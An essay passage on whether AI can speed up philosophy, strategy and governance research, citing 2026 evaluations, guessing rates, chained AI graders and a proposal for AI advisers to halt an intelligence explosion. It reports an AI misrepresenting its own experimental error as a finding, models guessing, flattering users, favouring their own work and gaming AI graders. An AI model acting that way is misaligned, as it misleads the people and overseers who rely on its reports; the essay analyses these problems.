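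This is nearly the reverse of what Finnveden wanted, which was AI that understands the world better before it can build dangerous things. Suppose AI makes research on new technologies ten times faster and research on how to govern them only twice as fast. One year then produces ten years' worth of new technology and two years' worth of governance research. Governance research falls eight years behind, even though AI has sped up both kinds of research and nobody has lied.

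Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, holds a similar view. According to *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate*, an essay in the newsletter Inspecting Intelligence, Dai argues that AI leans even further than people do towards short, easily checked tasks and is even worse than they are at philosophy. Dai fears that AI that is persuasive but weak at philosophy could derail the field. Philosophers are slow to correct one another's errors, and large numbers of confident, mediocre arguments would make that harder.

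Forethought shares a related concern of Dai's about metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works and what would count as progress in it. Without knowing what counts as progress, nobody knows what to reward an AI philosopher for. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai recalls repeatedly accusing academic philosophers and LessWrong's founder of being overconfident and underestimating how difficult philosophy is. If Dai is right, training AI to copy human experts may not solve the problem.

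### What the evidence from late 2026 shows

Mathematics has developed as the commenter described. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and by November AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. In physics, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open theoretical problems, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Not all of this work is mechanical. A leading expert on one of Paul Erdős's problems judged an AI solution fit for "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs.

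AI models do less well on tests of open-ended work. Epoch AI gave six models eleven realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about the same background as a new employee and one attempt at each task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reported in October that the best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's standards for its employees. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement.

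In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A minister's adviser could make the same kind of mistake with a badly designed survey, and the minister would have no way of knowing.

In the next round, in November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as its predecessor a month earlier, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, which is a perceptible improvement.

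Over the same period, GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on a general index of model ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). So a model can improve in general without getting better at Epoch's tasks. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a handful of tasks at one organisation with its own preferences, and none of the tasks resembles developing a twenty-year strategy.

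Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, also measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of them. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses at that rate on the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times, so about 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. If the other guesses on 4% of those 40, it gives one or two wrong answers, so under 3% are wrong.

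Current models can already achieve the lower rate. In October the firm measured 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Differences that large among leading models suggest that guessing depends on how companies train them and isn't an unavoidable result of intelligence.

The usual training reward gives a model nothing for a wrong answer and nothing for "I don't know", so it can only gain by guessing. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses w points. A model that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if

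p > w / (1 + w)

With w at 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The fix is easy for facts because somebody can look them up, but it doesn't teach a model to notice that a question is unsettled. The Inspecting Intelligence essay suggests testing this with questions that assume too much, such as why Gödel proved arithmetic inconsistent (he didn't) or which moral theory is correct. According to the essay, no known study has measured whether models push back less as this kind of training accumulates.

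Forecasting also fits poorly into the commenter's division. It is a matter of judgement, yet AI forecasters went from clearly behind the best people to about level with them in roughly a year. Answers that arrived in weeks or months were fast enough, especially once researchers could generate questions from old news, so feedback need not be as quick as it is in coding. Slow or missing feedback is still a serious obstacle for many of the questions that matter most for existential risk.

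### Replies to the objection

The best answer may come from the reader who wrote to Forethought about willingness. Most of what people believe about the world reaches them through long chains of retelling, so the main job is to trace claims to their sources, collect the best arguments on each side and notice when a witness is unreliable. AI greatly reduces the effort this clerical work takes, and it doesn't need deep insight to do so. Feedback is also available, since a person can quickly see whether a cited page supports a sentence.

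This reply works for fact tracers and much of the epistemic stack, but less well for the minister's adviser. It doesn't help with whether a machine is conscious, because the sources don't contain the answer.

Another reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that evidence can settle even claims that nobody can verify directly. Physicists are confident that a star still exists after it passes beyond the edge of the observable universe, although no one will ever observe it again, because well-tested laws of physics imply that nothing special happens there. The reader thought moral progress generally works the same way. But the example depends on precise laws tested thoroughly elsewhere, which strategy and ethics lack. The argument therefore shows that indirect evidence is possible in principle, but not that there is enough of it.

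A third reply is that companies will want AI to be good at conceptual thinking because ordinary science needs it. A biologist, for example, has to interpret experiments as well as run them. Companies therefore have a reason to improve AI's judgement wherever an experiment eventually shows who was right, but philosophy would benefit only if the skill carries over.

The Inspecting Intelligence essay proposes testing versions of a model saved partway through training, which AI companies probably already keep. Training on checkable answers may narrow the range of ideas a model produces and teach it to sound certain, so an earlier version might be better at philosophy than the finished product. There is some evidence of narrowing in coding and mathematics, where models with this training did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given many attempts at each. Other researchers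 dispute this result. The training also improves skills that philosophers need, such as keeping a long argument consistent, so the earlier version could be more original but less coherent.

The obvious shortcut is to have one AI grade another's philosophy. Forethought points out that this raises the question of whether errors shrink or compound from one system to the next. Suppose each generation of AI graders inherits a fraction r of the previous generation's bias and adds one unit of its own. The bias settles at

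1 / (1 − r)

units, which is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the bias grows without limit. Without ground truth, nobody can measure r directly.

The little evidence available isn't reassuring. The models in Hong's tests preferred their own output to better work by people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user intended. That is one blogger's impression, though it fits Epoch's results.

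People could also do more of the philosophy themselves. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field* blames slow publication and the pursuit of prestige for academic philosophy's failure to take on these problems, and thinks it would be easier to teach philosophy to AI safety researchers than to change what established philosophers study. Relying on people avoids the feedback problem in AI training, but people won't think any faster while everything else accelerates.

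### Whether honest advice could stop an intelligence explosion

One 2026 proposal relies on better AI advice to protect people from an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster until they far surpass people. It assumes that capable, honest AI advisers will already be helping governments and companies to plan. If an uncontrolled explosion is a likely and dangerous outcome, these advisers should notice and say so, and leaders who have learned to trust them could agree to stop. Better epistemic tools would then reduce the risk even if nobody solved the technical problem of controlling superhuman AI.

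Shared advice is valuable because it changes what each side expects the other to do. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to pause. If both pause, each gains 10 points. A company that pauses while its rival races loses 10, and a company that races gets nothing. Pausing makes sense only for a company that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause too. If both trust an adviser who recommends pausing, and each knows the other does, that probability rises. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to the plan.

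The plan fails if advice differs. If both companies listen to reckless advisers and come to believe that racing against a rival who pauses is worth 15 points, each will race whatever the other does, and both will end up with nothing. Even one such company prevents a pause, because its rival will expect it to race. Supporters of the proposal want shared institutions, such as structured debates between AI systems, to keep advice from diverging.

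They also expect AI developers to have reasons to train their models not to voice concerns about AI development. Flattery is another obstacle, since a model that tells people what they want to hear will encourage an ambitious executive to carry on. They would like AI advisers to behave more like doctors, who serve a patient's health even against the patient's wishes and also have duties to the public.

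The feedback objection applies fully here, and to Gooen's similar hope that developers would use their own tools to decide when to stop. A critic of the proposal asked whether anyone could make AI good at long-range strategy without making it much more capable in general. If not, success might bring the explosion closer before anyone was ready for it.

The answer was that it might take better training methods, large collections of data on good informal reasoning, or elaborate scaffolds around existing models. Scaffolds are the safest of these because they add less directly to the models' own abilities. The Future of Life Foundation's competition for tools to investigate disputed cases might produce early versions.

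Even a correct warning from an AI system could be easy to dismiss. An AI system that helps build a better one is working on its own replacement, so it may have a self-interested reason to recommend stopping. A company that wanted to continue could point this out, and nobody would have a track record on intelligence explosions to show that the advice was honest.
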